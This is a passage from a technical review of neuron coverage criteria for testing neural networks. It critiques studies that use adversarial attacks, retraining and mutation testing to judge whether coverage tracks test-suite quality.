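The researchers tried seven values of λ: 0, 1, 10 and so on to 100,000. They targeted one layer at a time, usually choosing six evenly spaced layers in the larger networks. For PGD they also varied epsilon. For CW they set a parameter listed as "c (confidence)" to 0, 20 or 40. This is CW's κ, the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed the others, not the constant c.

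The table shows the effect on coverage at a threshold of 0.2. The increases are relative, so a 10% increase on 20% coverage gives 22%.

| Network | Task | Coverage by seeds | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Digits | 61.2% | 22.6% | 61.7% |
| FCNet10 | Digits | 16.8% | 54.7% | 98.9% |
| Conv1DNet | Digits | 12.7% | 8.8% | 45.3% |
| Conv2DNet | Digits | 23.9% | 9.1% | 36.5% |
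| ResNet56 | Photographs | 26.9% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet121 | Photographs | 12.9% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| DAVE2 | Steering | 13.3% | 4.4% | 30.6% |
| DAVE2-N | Steering | 14.7% | 26.8% | 59.3% |

The method did not always raise coverage. For DAVE2, average coverage fell by 5.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 16.2% at 0.75.

### Defects, naturalness and impartiality

Harel-Canada and colleagues scored each suite in three ways. The first was defect detection, which they equated with the attack success rate and calculated as 1 minus the network's accuracy on the perturbed suite. This accuracy is calculated over all 100 images, so any seed that the network already misclassified can count as a defect. The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 93.4% and 95.0% on unaltered test images, so an unperturbed suite would typically score about 5% to 7%.

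A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class, so the researchers divided the range from −25° to 25° into 25 intervals of 2° and treated each interval as a class. The boundaries fall at odd numbers of degrees. If the correct angle is 0.9°, an output of 1.1° therefore counts as a defect, but −0.9° does not.

They measured naturalness with the Inception Score and FID, but left out MNIST because both scores suit digits poorly. They describe FID here as a distance from the original images, so a suite that the attack has hardly changed should score close to zero.

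The third measure, output impartiality, is the evenness of the network's answers across the classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues reasoned that a suite should exercise varied outputs, and that one which makes the network answer "8" every time has tested little. They borrowed the formula from ecology, where Pielou's evenness measures how equally a population is divided among species. If pₖ is the share of answers that go to class k, and there are C classes, then:

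impartiality = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log C

The published formula omits the minus sign, without which the score could never be positive. If a digit network answers "8" for half of the images in a suite and gives five other answers for a tenth of the images each, the score is (0.347 + 1.151) / 2.303 = 0.65. A suite scores 1 if the network gives all ten answers equally often, and 0 if it gives the same answer for every image.

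### The correlations

For each network, attack and coverage threshold, the researchers calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and each score. They called a correlation strong if its size was at least 0.7 and moderate if it was between 0.3 and 0.7. They hypothesized that coverage would have a strong positive correlation with quality. Because a lower FID is better, they treated a rise in FID with coverage as a negative result in the table.

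| Measure of quality | Correlations | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Output impartiality | 64 | 3 | 21 |

The hypothesis that higher neuron coverage makes a better suite clearly fails. But the counts of negative correlations include many weak ones and some that are not statistically significant. Of the 33 negative correlations with defect detection, only one was strong (−0.83, for DenseNet121 under CW at a threshold of 0). The seeds already activated 96.46% of that network's neurons at this threshold, and the largest relative increase in coverage was 0.06%, so this correlation rests on tiny differences.

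Results also varied by network. The only two strong positive correlations with defect detection came from FCNet10 under CW, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. ResNet56 had five moderate positive correlations, between 0.52 and 0.59, which count as failures of the hypothesis. At thresholds above 0, the averages across networks lay between −0.08 and 0.09. The 64 correlations are also not independent, because all four thresholds use the same suites. The defect results therefore fit a lack of consistent relationship better than they fit coverage doing harm.

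The case against coverage is stronger for naturalness. For DAVE2 under PGD, at a threshold of 0.2, coverage correlated at −0.89 with the Inception Score and 0.97 with FID. Harel-Canada and colleagues show two sets of perturbed CIFAR-10 images. The set with 14% more coverage is visibly more distorted and has an FID of 2.96, compared with 0.10 for the other. However, 8 of the 32 FID correlations have the opposite sign, and more than half of the naturalness results for PGD are not significant.

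### Impartiality and failed attacks

According to the abstract, higher coverage leads to more biased predictions, but the correlations do not support this, since 39 were positive and only 21 were negative.

The main evidence for bias comes from a separate experiment with Conv2DNet. The researchers first measured the coverage produced by 100 images of each digit at ten thresholds. On average, eights produced the most coverage and sixes the least. They then perturbed 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, and 45% of the network's answers became "8". This supports their explanation that an attack can easily raise coverage by making images resemble a class that already activates many neurons.

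That example is only one suite, though, and across all the suites for the same network at the same threshold, coverage had almost no correlation with impartiality (−0.02 under CW and 0.11 under PGD). The paper's impartiality score for the example, 0.26, is also impossible under its own definition. If one class receives 45% of the answers, the score is lowest when all the other answers go to a single class, and even then it is 0.30. The thesis gives 0.74 for the same suite, so the published figure appears to be 1 minus the correct one.

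The impartiality measure has a further problem, which is that a failed attack scores well. Every suite starts with equal numbers from each class, so if the attack changes none of the answers, an accurate network's answers stay almost perfectly balanced. The correlations at a threshold of 0.2 suggest that this matters:

| Network | CW: defects | CW: impartiality | PGD: defects | PGD: impartiality |
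|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | −0.23 | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.74 |
| FCNet10 | 0.76 | −0.70 | −0.16 | 0.34 |
| Conv1DNet | – | 0.08 | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Conv2DNet | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| ResNet56 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| DAVE2 | −0.17 | – | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| DAVE2-N | – | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.19 |

In 10 of the 13 pairs with both figures, coverage's correlations with defects and with impartiality have opposite signs. Where higher coverage was correlated with fewer defects, it was usually also correlated with more impartial answers, probably because more of the images had kept their original answers. A tester using impartiality should therefore calculate it only for suites with similar attack success rates, or only for the images that the network misclassified.

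### Competition with the attack

The new term also rewards the attack for evening out neuron activations. In the five-neuron example, doing so lowers the divergence by about 0.23, which improves the objective by about 0.23 at a λ of 1 but by more than 23,000 at a λ of 100,000. The distance part of the objective can never exceed 1, because no pixel can change by more than 1. At high weights, the attack therefore favors evening out activations, even if the network then classifies the image correctly.

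Average attack success fell steadily as the weight on the added term rose, from 65% with no added term to 53%, 51%, 48%, 43%, 38% and finally 35% at the highest weight. If a higher weight also raises coverage, coverage and attack success will move in opposite directions even if coverage has no effect on how many faults a suite can find.

The way the researchers grouped the data makes this hard to rule out. According to the thesis, they grouped suites only by network and attack, so each correlation combines suites with different weights, target layers and values of epsilon or κ. The following invented results for four suites show how this can mislead:

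| λ | Coverage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 0 | 22% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 32% | 40% |

At each weight, the suite with more coverage finds more errors, yet the correlation across all four suites is −0.87. Separate correlations for each combination of settings would show whether the same reversal happened in the real data. Another control would be to add a term that competes with the attack but doesn't raise coverage, such as one that keeps activations close to their values on the seed.

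The attacks were also fairly weak without the added term. Their average success rate was 65%, which is low when CW is one of the two attacks, even allowing for PGD runs at small limits and for the steering networks. One possible cause is that the CW objective includes the largest pixel change directly. Carlini and Wagner had found that this form works very badly as an L-infinity attack. A stronger attack's success rate might have fallen less with a second goal added.

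The new term also tests only one way of raising coverage. As written, it rewards an image for activating all the neurons in a layer about equally. A suite can reach the same coverage with images that each activate different neurons, and this variety is closer to what a tester wants. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a related criticism of coverage itself. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture containing both gives complete coverage of the pair, even if the suite has no scene with only a vehicle, only a sign or neither.

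To check whether their results depended on their own generator, the researchers repeated the analysis with DeepXplore and with DeepTest, which looks for steering errors by transforming road images. No correlation for DeepXplore was strong enough to support any of the three hypotheses. DeepTest produced one that was, between coverage and impartiality at a threshold of 0.5. Both generators turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the expected answer, so their failure counts include invalid tests. (The paper describes its own suites' FID scores as 458 and 3,887 times "higher" than those of DeepXplore and DeepTest, but it must mean better, since it calls its own suites more natural.) These results extend the finding that coverage is an unreliable guide but do not show that coverage causes harm.

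Harel-Canada and colleagues write that their result is "about a lack of correlation, not causation", and that they do not claim neuron coverage is useless. But their conclusion says that increasing coverage is harmful. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that adding this particular term to these attacks made them find fewer errors.

### Suites of equal size

One way to avoid the competition is to generate all the images before measuring coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* and, unlike earlier experiments, also controlled for the number of inputs.

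They first showed why size matters. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured their *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) in a ResNet-20 network. Then they added either the other 5,000 test images or 5,000 images made with CW:

| Suite | KMNC |
|---|---|
| 5,000 natural images | 58.53% |
| The same images plus 5,000 more natural images | 64.50% |
| The same images plus 5,000 CW images | 63.83% |

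The natural images raised coverage slightly more than the CW images did, so the increase after adding attacked images is not evidence here that the criterion responds to errors. The same doubt applies to the increases that *DeepGauge* reported.

In their main study, Chen and colleagues built suites of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs by mixing natural and attacked inputs in random proportions. They made 500 suites for each combination of suite size, attack, and network-dataset pair. The nine pairs included image classification, speech recognition and steering tasks. They then checked whether coverage rose with the share of attacked inputs, and whether it rose with the share of inputs the network got wrong. These shares differ because some attacks fail and some natural inputs cause errors. For the second check, they also built suites from natural inputs alone.

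Neuron coverage and the four other criteria based on individual neurons generally had no moderate or strong positive correlation with either share. Surprise coverage did better, and its likelihood-based version had at least a moderate positive correlation in more than half of the pairings. However, the researchers found that version unstable and its parameters hard to set.

This design removes the conflict between two objectives, but low correlations can have another cause. If natural and attacked inputs activate partly different neurons, a suite with half of each may cover more neurons than a suite with only one kind. Coverage would then rise and then fall as the share of attacked inputs grew, and its correlation with that share could be close to zero even though coverage depended on the mixture. Plotting coverage against the share would reveal this pattern.

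### Coverage-guided generators against PGD

If coverage is a good guide, a generator that follows it should find errors efficiently. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared PGD with DeepHunter by generating 1,000 images with each method for each of eight networks. DeepHunter makes random changes to an image, such as rotating, blurring or brightening it, and uses coverage to guide the search.

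PGD caused more errors than DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks, with a success rate between 99.8% and 100%, while DeepHunter's ranged from 61.7% to 94.4%. The exception was VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 network, where DeepHunter reached 94.4% and PGD 88.7%.

DeepHunter's images also had much larger L-infinity distances from their seeds than PGD's. On MNIST, the distances were 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.3 for PGD. These figures overstate the difference in quality, because rotating a digit slightly can turn a white pixel black, which gives a distance of 1 but leaves the digit readable. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that L-infinity distance is a poor measure for such changes.

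PGD follows gradients and DeepHunter makes random changes, so the two methods differ in much more than their use of coverage. PGD was usually the better generator, but the comparison does not show that coverage guidance made DeepHunter worse. A fairer test of the guidance would run DeepHunter with and without it.

In another experiment, they altered a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched for errors, and it still succeeded on almost every image. An attack can therefore find errors without raising coverage. The result also shows that a second goal need not weaken an attack much. However, keeping coverage steady may be easier than raising it, and the networks and settings differed from those of Harel-Canada and colleagues.

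In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network, higher-resolution satellite images and FGSM as a second gradient method. The gradient methods again caused significantly more errors than DeepHunter (p < 0.001). To test whether the kinds of changes DeepHunter makes to images explained its lower success rate, they ran one version restricted to changes such as brightness and noise, and another restricted to changes such as rotation and blurring. The two versions' error rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.45).

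### Coverage and robustness after retraining

Yan and colleagues also asked whether training on images that raise coverage makes a network more robust. Starting from the original training set, they added 250 images at a time, choosing those that raised coverage most, until they had added 2,500. They retrained the network on each of the 11 training sets, including the original, and scored it on 11 measures based on attacks.

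None of these robustness measures improved steadily as coverage rose. The researchers summarised the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares how often two quantities rank pairs of cases in the same order with how often they rank them in opposite orders. The values lay between −0.4 and 0.4 for every combination of coverage criterion and robustness measure. The amount of training data rose along with coverage in this design, so any gain in robustness might not have been due to coverage, but even the two together produced no steady gain.

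Yang and colleagues removed much of that ambiguity. They used DeepHunter to generate images that the network misclassified, divided them into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on one group or the other. If coverage identifies more useful tests, the first group should produce better networks. The two sets of networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487, though the study could have missed a small benefit. It is still the most direct test of coverage among these studies, because both groups consist of errors from the same generator.

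Both studies found that retraining mainly helps against the kind of change used to produce the training images. For one network that reads house numbers, Yan and colleagues found that retraining on images from coverage-guided testing raised accuracy on such images by 6.9 percentage points but left accuracy under PGD at 0%. Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy under PGD to 46.6% but lowered accuracy on the coverage-guided images by 4.8 points. Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient-based training tends to reduce accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Such training protected networks no better against DeepHunter's brightness and noise changes than against rotation and blurring.

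A generator like DeepHunter finds different errors from PGD, so a tester has a reason to use it even if PGD finds more. But the benefit may come from its random changes to the images, and these experiments do not show that coverage contributes.

### Coverage and robustness across networks

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained 100 networks and measured the coverage that the original test set achieved on each. They compared this coverage with two estimates of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how large a perturbation has to be before it can change a network's answer, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

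Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Among the other criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) had a positive correlation with robustness, and that correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

These results are sometimes cited alongside those of Harel-Canada and colleagues, but they come from a different comparison, in which the images stayed the same and the networks changed. A negative correlation here means that the test set activated a larger share of neurons in the less robust networks, not that a suite with higher coverage is worse at testing any one network. The result adds to the earlier evidence against using coverage to choose between networks.

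### Where the studies agree and differ

The table sets out what each comparison varied and what, apart from coverage, could explain its result.

| Comparison | What varied | Measure of quality | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Weight of the added term, target layer, attack settings | Attack success, naturalness, impartiality | The added term competes with the attack |
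| Chen and colleagues | Share of attacked inputs in suites of equal size | Share of attacked inputs, share of errors | Mixed suites may cover most |
| Yan and colleagues, generators | The whole generator | Attack success, size of change | Gradients and kinds of change differ |
| Yang and colleagues, retraining | Whether added errors raise coverage | Quality of the retrained network | A small benefit may go undetected |
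| Dong and colleagues | The network | Estimated robustness | Networks differ in other ways too |

None of these studies found a dependable positive relationship between neuron coverage and quality. They used different generators, networks and definitions of quality, so no single design flaw explains all the results. Testers should not assume that a suite has improved just because its neuron coverage has risen, or discard a failure just because it adds no coverage.

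The studies disagree on whether raising coverage does harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues say it does, but their comparison is the most likely to be affected by competition between objectives. Chen and colleagues, who measured coverage only on finished images, reported no general positive relationship for neuron coverage, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in either direction.

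Chen and colleagues found surprise coverage promising, while Yan and colleagues found only low correlations between surprise and robustness. These results are compatible because the first concerns the share of errors in a suite and the second concerns a network's robustness after retraining. A criterion could help identify suites with many errors without helping to select the images most useful for training.

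Researchers also disagree about whether code coverage is a good measure of testing in ordinary software. Yan and colleagues treat the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, and present neuron coverage as having no such link. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found no strong correlation between a suite's code coverage and its ability to find defects. If that research is right, the weak results for neuron coverage resemble those for code coverage, which inspired it.

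A more decisive experiment would start with a large pool of valid failures from one attack at fixed settings. The tester would draw pairs of suites from this pool with the same number of failures but different coverage. Because the failure counts match, the tester would compare how many distinct faults each suite exposes.

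## Ranking coverage criteria by their response to attack-generated suites

Researchers who propose a new coverage criterion have to show that it improves on older ones. They cannot compare scores directly, because 70% under one criterion and 50% under another measure different things. Some therefore assume an order of quality for attack-generated and natural test suites, then check which criteria rank the suites in that order.

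Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) took this approach in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, which introduced a criterion called Neural Coverage (NLC). They listed eight requirements for a good criterion, such as using neurons' continuous outputs without a threshold, taking account of how neurons vary together, and having no settings for the user to choose. They found that only NLC met all eight, and it also did best in their experiments. Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute both the criterion and the assumed order of the suites.

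### How Neural Coverage is calculated

Neuron coverage (NC) counts the neurons that pass a threshold, while NLC measures how widely neurons' outputs spread across a suite. For one neuron with output o, the spread is the variance:

variance = E[(o − E[o])²]

E stands for the average over the suite. For two neurons, the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together:

covariance = E[(o₁ − E[o₁])(o₂ − E[o₂])]

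Each layer has a covariance matrix, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. For a layer of m neurons, NLC sums the absolute values of all the entries and divides by m². The network's NLC is the sum of its layers' values.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two test inputs produce the outputs (1, 2) and (3, 6). The variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is 2. The matrix contains the covariance twice, so the layer's NLC is (1 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25.

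### The assumed orders and the scores

Yuan and colleagues compared these suites:

| Suite | Contents | Assumed place |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The 10,000 natural test images | Reference |
| PGD | PGD images that fool the network | Above Test |
| CW | CW images that fool the network | Above Test |
| AP | 1,000 random test images with CW or PGD perturbations that leave the network's answers unchanged | Below Test but above 0 |

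Yuan and colleagues placed the PGD and CW suites above the test set because these suites reveal more failures. The AP (adversarially perturbed) suite is a control, because a criterion might respond to attacked images only because the perturbations are unusual, whether or not the network fails. AP contains such perturbations but adds no failures, and it is a tenth of the size of the test set, so they expected it to score lower.

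For a ResNet network on CIFAR-10, they reported these scores for NC, neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and NLC:

| Criterion | Test | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 2.15 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| NBC | 0 | 3.94 | 13.83 |
| NLC | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 |

Each criterion has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable. (A full test set normally activates far more than 2% of a network's neurons, so the NC figures are probably gains over a starting level.)

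Both attacked suites scored below the test set on NC, contrary to the assumed order, but above it on NBC and NLC. Many older criteria also passed this part of the comparison, but AP scored below the test set only on NLC. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria were responding to the perturbations rather than the failures.

### Size, novelty and distance

The suites differ in size as well as in failures. The attacked images came from 50,000 training images, five times the number in the test set. Size could explain part of the rise in NBC, but not the fall in NC. It is also a less plausible explanation for the NLC result, because variance does not automatically grow with the number of inputs. For example, repeating every input five times leaves the variance unchanged.

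Yuan and colleagues also attacked test images, which made the suites similar in size and removed any difference between training and test seeds. According to Kim and colleagues, many of the older criteria they tested ranked the attacked suites above the test set. The case for NLC therefore depended heavily on the AP control, because response to attacks was not enough to distinguish NLC from other criteria.

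Even with equal sizes, the perturbations themselves may raise a score. In their comparison on language models, Ren and colleagues used attacks that change letters or words. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 perturbed texts that it still got right or 5,000 that it got wrong. The table shows the average rise in NBC, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Type of language model | Harmless changes added | Errors added |
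|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, such as Llama 2 | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| Encoder-only, such as BERT | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| Encoder-decoder, such as T5 | 0.208 | 0.199 |

Nearly all of NBC's response came from adding new, perturbed texts, whether or not the model misclassified them. The sizes of these effects may differ for images generated by CW and PGD attacks.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested why attacks can make fine-grained criteria look effective. These criteria divide a network's behaviour into many small regions. In the paper's early experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout these regions, while the available natural samples were sparse.

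The difference between the PGD and CW scores raises another doubt about what NLC measures. NLC is almost ten times as high for PGD, but both suites contain only images that fool the network, so the share of failures cannot explain the gap. A likely cause is that PGD images usually lie further past the decision boundary than CW images, so their neuron outputs change more. Variance depends on squared distances, which magnifies the effect.

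NLC also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but multiplies the last layer's contribution to NLC by 100.

### Falling coverage and test order

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion in the usual sense, because its value can fall when a tester adds tests. In ordinary software testing, a new test cannot undo what earlier tests covered, so coverage never falls as tests are added.

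Suppose two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 gives

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite contains everything in the smaller one but scores 37.5% lower.

Changes in covariance can cause a similar fall. In the earlier two-neuron example, the outputs (1, 2) and (3, 6) gave an NLC of 2.25. Adding inputs with outputs (1, 6) and (3, 2) covers every combination of these values. The variances are still 1 and 4, but the covariance drops to 0 because the neurons now vary independently, and NLC falls to 5 / 4 = 1.25. For given variances, NLC is highest when the neurons are perfectly correlated, even though independent neurons would produce more combinations of values.

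Average NLC also fell in real suites when Ren and colleagues added texts from three attacks to the original texts for three language models, and it did so in all nine cases. Adding an input lowers a neuron's variance if the neuron's output for that input lies within about one standard deviation of the mean, so inputs similar to those already in the suite tend to reduce NLC. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 scores because Yuan and colleagues scored attacked images on their own, while Ren and colleagues mixed attacked texts with natural ones.

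Yuan and colleagues had recognised the problem and proposed updating NLC only when a new input raises it. This prevents the value from falling during a run, but it makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the ±5 pair comes first, NLC rises to 25, and adding the ±10 pair raises it to 62.5. If the ±10 pair comes first, NLC reaches 100 and stays there, because including the ±5 pair would lower it.

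To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues ran the same test sets through six networks in 20 random orders. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest NLC, as a share of the highest:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

Variation of this size could reverse the order of two suites whose scores differ by a few per cent, but it would not reverse the order of the test set and CW, whose reported scores are 1.0 and 2.4. A tester who uses the updated version should therefore run each suite in several random orders and report the range.

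NLC also has no upper limit, so developers cannot use it to measure what share of the testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues argued that coverage of neural networks is not directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should simply try to maximise NLC. Kim and colleagues reply that this gives no guidance on when to stop testing. They accept that NLC could help guide a test generator or compare suites, as long as users allow for its tendency to fall. They also think Yuan and colleagues' separate experiment on guiding a generator was properly designed.

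### One layer and one number

NLC is meant to combine information from every layer, but the last layer supplied over 89% of the total for every network that Kim and colleagues examined. A layer with large outputs has large variances, which can hide changes in the other layers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a possible defense of NLC, that deeper layers represent more meaningful features, but a tester who wants only the last layer could measure it directly. Measuring every layer requires a separate score for each, which can leave two suites without a clear order because each may have higher coverage in a different layer.

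Adding up absolute values also discards information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues suggest using the matrix's determinant, which measures the volume the outputs spread over. In the two-neuron example, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0 for the first two inputs and 1 × 4 − 0 × 0 = 4 for all four. The four-input suite, which has more combinations, therefore scores higher on the determinant but lower on NLC.

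The determinant is only a partial remedy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would share NLC's basic problems, including falling values and no upper limit, and would take longer to compute. The determinant is also zero if any neuron has the same output for every test, or if the suite's inputs do not outnumber the layer's neurons. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, every suite of up to 2,048 inputs would score zero.

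### Finding failures and covering behaviour

A suite can be good at finding failures and still have low coverage. Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually executes less of the program than a large suite of passing tests. A suite of PGD images may likewise concentrate on unusual behaviour and leave much of the network's normal behaviour unexercised. NC's lower scores for the attacked suites may therefore be correct, even though they contradict the assumed order.

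If the aim is only to find the suite with more failures, a coverage criterion adds little here, because the tester can count the wrong answers. Coverage would be more useful if it identified gaps that the failure count misses, but this comparison does not test whether it does.

Kim and colleagues also question AP's place. Its perturbations do not change the network's predictions, but they may move images closer to the decision boundary. If a developer later retrains the network and the boundary shifts slightly, these images may be among the first to change class. AP could then detect faults that the original images miss.

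### Mutants as a yardstick

Kim and colleagues tested that possibility with mutants, which are copies of a network or its training program with deliberately inserted faults. They generated the mutants with DeepCrime, a tool that changes the data or program before training, for example by mislabeling data, removing data or setting an unsuitable learning rate. DeepCrime's developers proposed 35 kinds of fault based on real mistakes and implemented 24 of them, according to *DeepMetis* (2021).

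A test suite "kills" a mutant if it reveals a difference from the original network. One wrong answer is not enough, because two networks trained in the same way can disagree by chance. By default, DeepCrime trains 20 copies of the original and 20 of the mutant, then compares their accuracies on the suite. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, give the rule for killing a mutant:

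p < 0.05 and effect size ≥ 0.5

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average accuracies divided by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose the original networks average 92.0%, the mutated networks average 91.7%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The effect size is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. With 20 networks in each group, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the suite kills the mutant. DeepCrime uses a related statistical model to calculate the p-value.

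On CIFAR-10, the natural test set killed 44 of Kim and colleagues' 101 mutants (43.6%), and the harmlessly perturbed images killed 46 (45.5%). Kim and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to the assumption that the natural test set is better at revealing faults.

A gap of two mutants is too small to show that perturbation improved the suite. Even if the 46 mutants included all of the other 44, a sign test on the remaining two would give a p-value of 0.5. Any smaller overlap would give a higher p-value.

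The verdicts also depend on which networks the tester happens to train. Tambon and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST by training 200 ordinary networks and 200 for each of five mutants, which had varying amounts of training data removed. They repeatedly drew groups of 20 and applied DeepCrime's rule with the same test set:

| Training data removed | Comparisons that declared a mutant killed |
|---|---|
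| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

Only the largest fault gave a stable result. If ten of the 101 CIFAR-10 mutants were borderline, each with an even chance of being killed, the number killed would vary between sets of trained networks with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the tester used the same networks for both suites, the two totals would tend to rise and fall together, but a difference of two kills would still be weak evidence.

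Size also matters, because Yuan and colleagues made AP from 1,000 images, whereas Kim and colleagues describe perturbing the original test set of 10,000. Kim and colleagues' experiment therefore removes the size difference that helped to justify the original order. A perturbed suite of 1,000 might have killed fewer mutants than the full test set. The result casts doubt on the idea that harmlessly perturbed images are inherently poor tests, but it doesn't show whether Yuan and colleagues ordered their own two suites correctly.

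### The order based on diversity

Yuan and colleagues also ranked suites by diversity. They added random noise of up to 0.1 to 100 test images to make two suites, one of 10,000 images and one of 100,000. They assumed that the natural test set should have the highest coverage, followed by the larger noisy suite and then the smaller one.

Kim and colleagues object that diversity has no single definition. On CIFAR-10, they compared average histograms of neuron outputs using a divergence measure that is zero for identical histograms. Noisy suites made from 100 random images had an average divergence of only 5.87 × 10⁻⁵ from the full test set. When all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images, the divergence was nearly 200 times as large.

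This shows that the choice of the 100 images matters. It is weaker evidence that the noisy suites are as diverse as the test set, because two suites can have similar average histograms even if one lacks rare behaviour. In a second example, Kim and colleagues divided the test set into 40 clusters and found that 40 images, one from each, represented its diversity. But any set with one image from each cluster gets the maximum score under a measure that counts clusters.

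Ren and colleagues repeated the diversity test with language models, replacing image noise with small changes to text. Counting from their printed scores, the criteria reproduced the full order in these numbers of cases:

| Criterion | Cases in the expected order |
|---|---|
| NC | 11 of 15 |
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | 14 of 15 |
| NBC | 5 of 5 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | 5 of 5 |
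| Causality-aware coverage | 5 of 5 |
| NLC | 1 of 5 |
| NLC, updated only when it rises | 2 of 5 |

Causality-aware coverage, a newer criterion, estimates which connections between neurons the suite's outputs can recover.

NLC did worst in this table, but it ranked the natural texts above both perturbed suites in all five cases. Its errors were in ordering the two perturbed suites, which used the same few texts and differed mainly in size. Criteria that count regions tend to rise as inputs are added, but variance, which NLC measures, may not. NLC's poor result could therefore be an advantage for a tester who doesn't consider a suite more diverse because it has more near-copies.

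### Nested suites

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing test suites that each contain the previous one. The largest suite can then detect everything the smaller ones detect, so we can say it is at least as strong without a separate theory of diversity. A criterion that never falls when tests are added cannot score a larger suite below a smaller one, so the useful comparison is how much the score rises at each step.

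To control for size, the tester can extend several copies of one suite, adding the same number of inputs to each but using a different kind of input for each copy.

An experiment by Ren and colleagues comes close to this design. They took 2,500 correctly classified texts from one class, then added 2,500 more from either the same class or another one. These are the average scores for the language model BERT:

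| Criterion | One class, 2,500 texts | One class, 5,000 texts | Two classes, 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.590 | 0.675 | 0.830 |
| NBC | 0.399 | 0.420 | 0.496 |
| NLC | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

All three criteria rose more when the added texts came from a new class, with NC rising almost three times as much, NBC between four and five times as much, and NLC more than 13 times as much. NLC was therefore the most selective of the three on this test. But the model classified all of these texts correctly, so the test measured how the criteria respond to variety, not how well they find faults.

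A similar experiment for CW and PGD would start with a set of natural images and make three larger suites by adding 1,000 new natural images, 1,000 harmlessly perturbed images, or 1,000 adversarial examples. The two perturbed groups should use the same seeds and similar perturbation sizes, so that comparing them separates the response to errors from the response to perturbation. The suite with new natural images would show how much coverage increases simply from adding inputs.

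### Seeded faults

Comparing nested suites shows that the larger one is at least as strong, but not how much stronger. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using real faults or mutants as well. A tester could draw many suites of equal size, measure the coverage and the number of mutants killed for each, and check which criterion gives higher scores to the more effective suites. This does not require assuming that attacked images are better or worse than natural ones.

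The best mutants for this purpose survive weak suites but not strong ones. A mutant that every suite kills, or that none does, cannot help to rank them. *MuFF* (2025) describes a tool that looks for mutants of the useful kind. The tool changes networks after training, which avoids training each mutant from scratch.

That saving can be large. DeepCrime trains each mutant 20 times by default, so 101 mutants require 2,020 trained networks, plus 20 copies of the original. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites results in which MuFF generated mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

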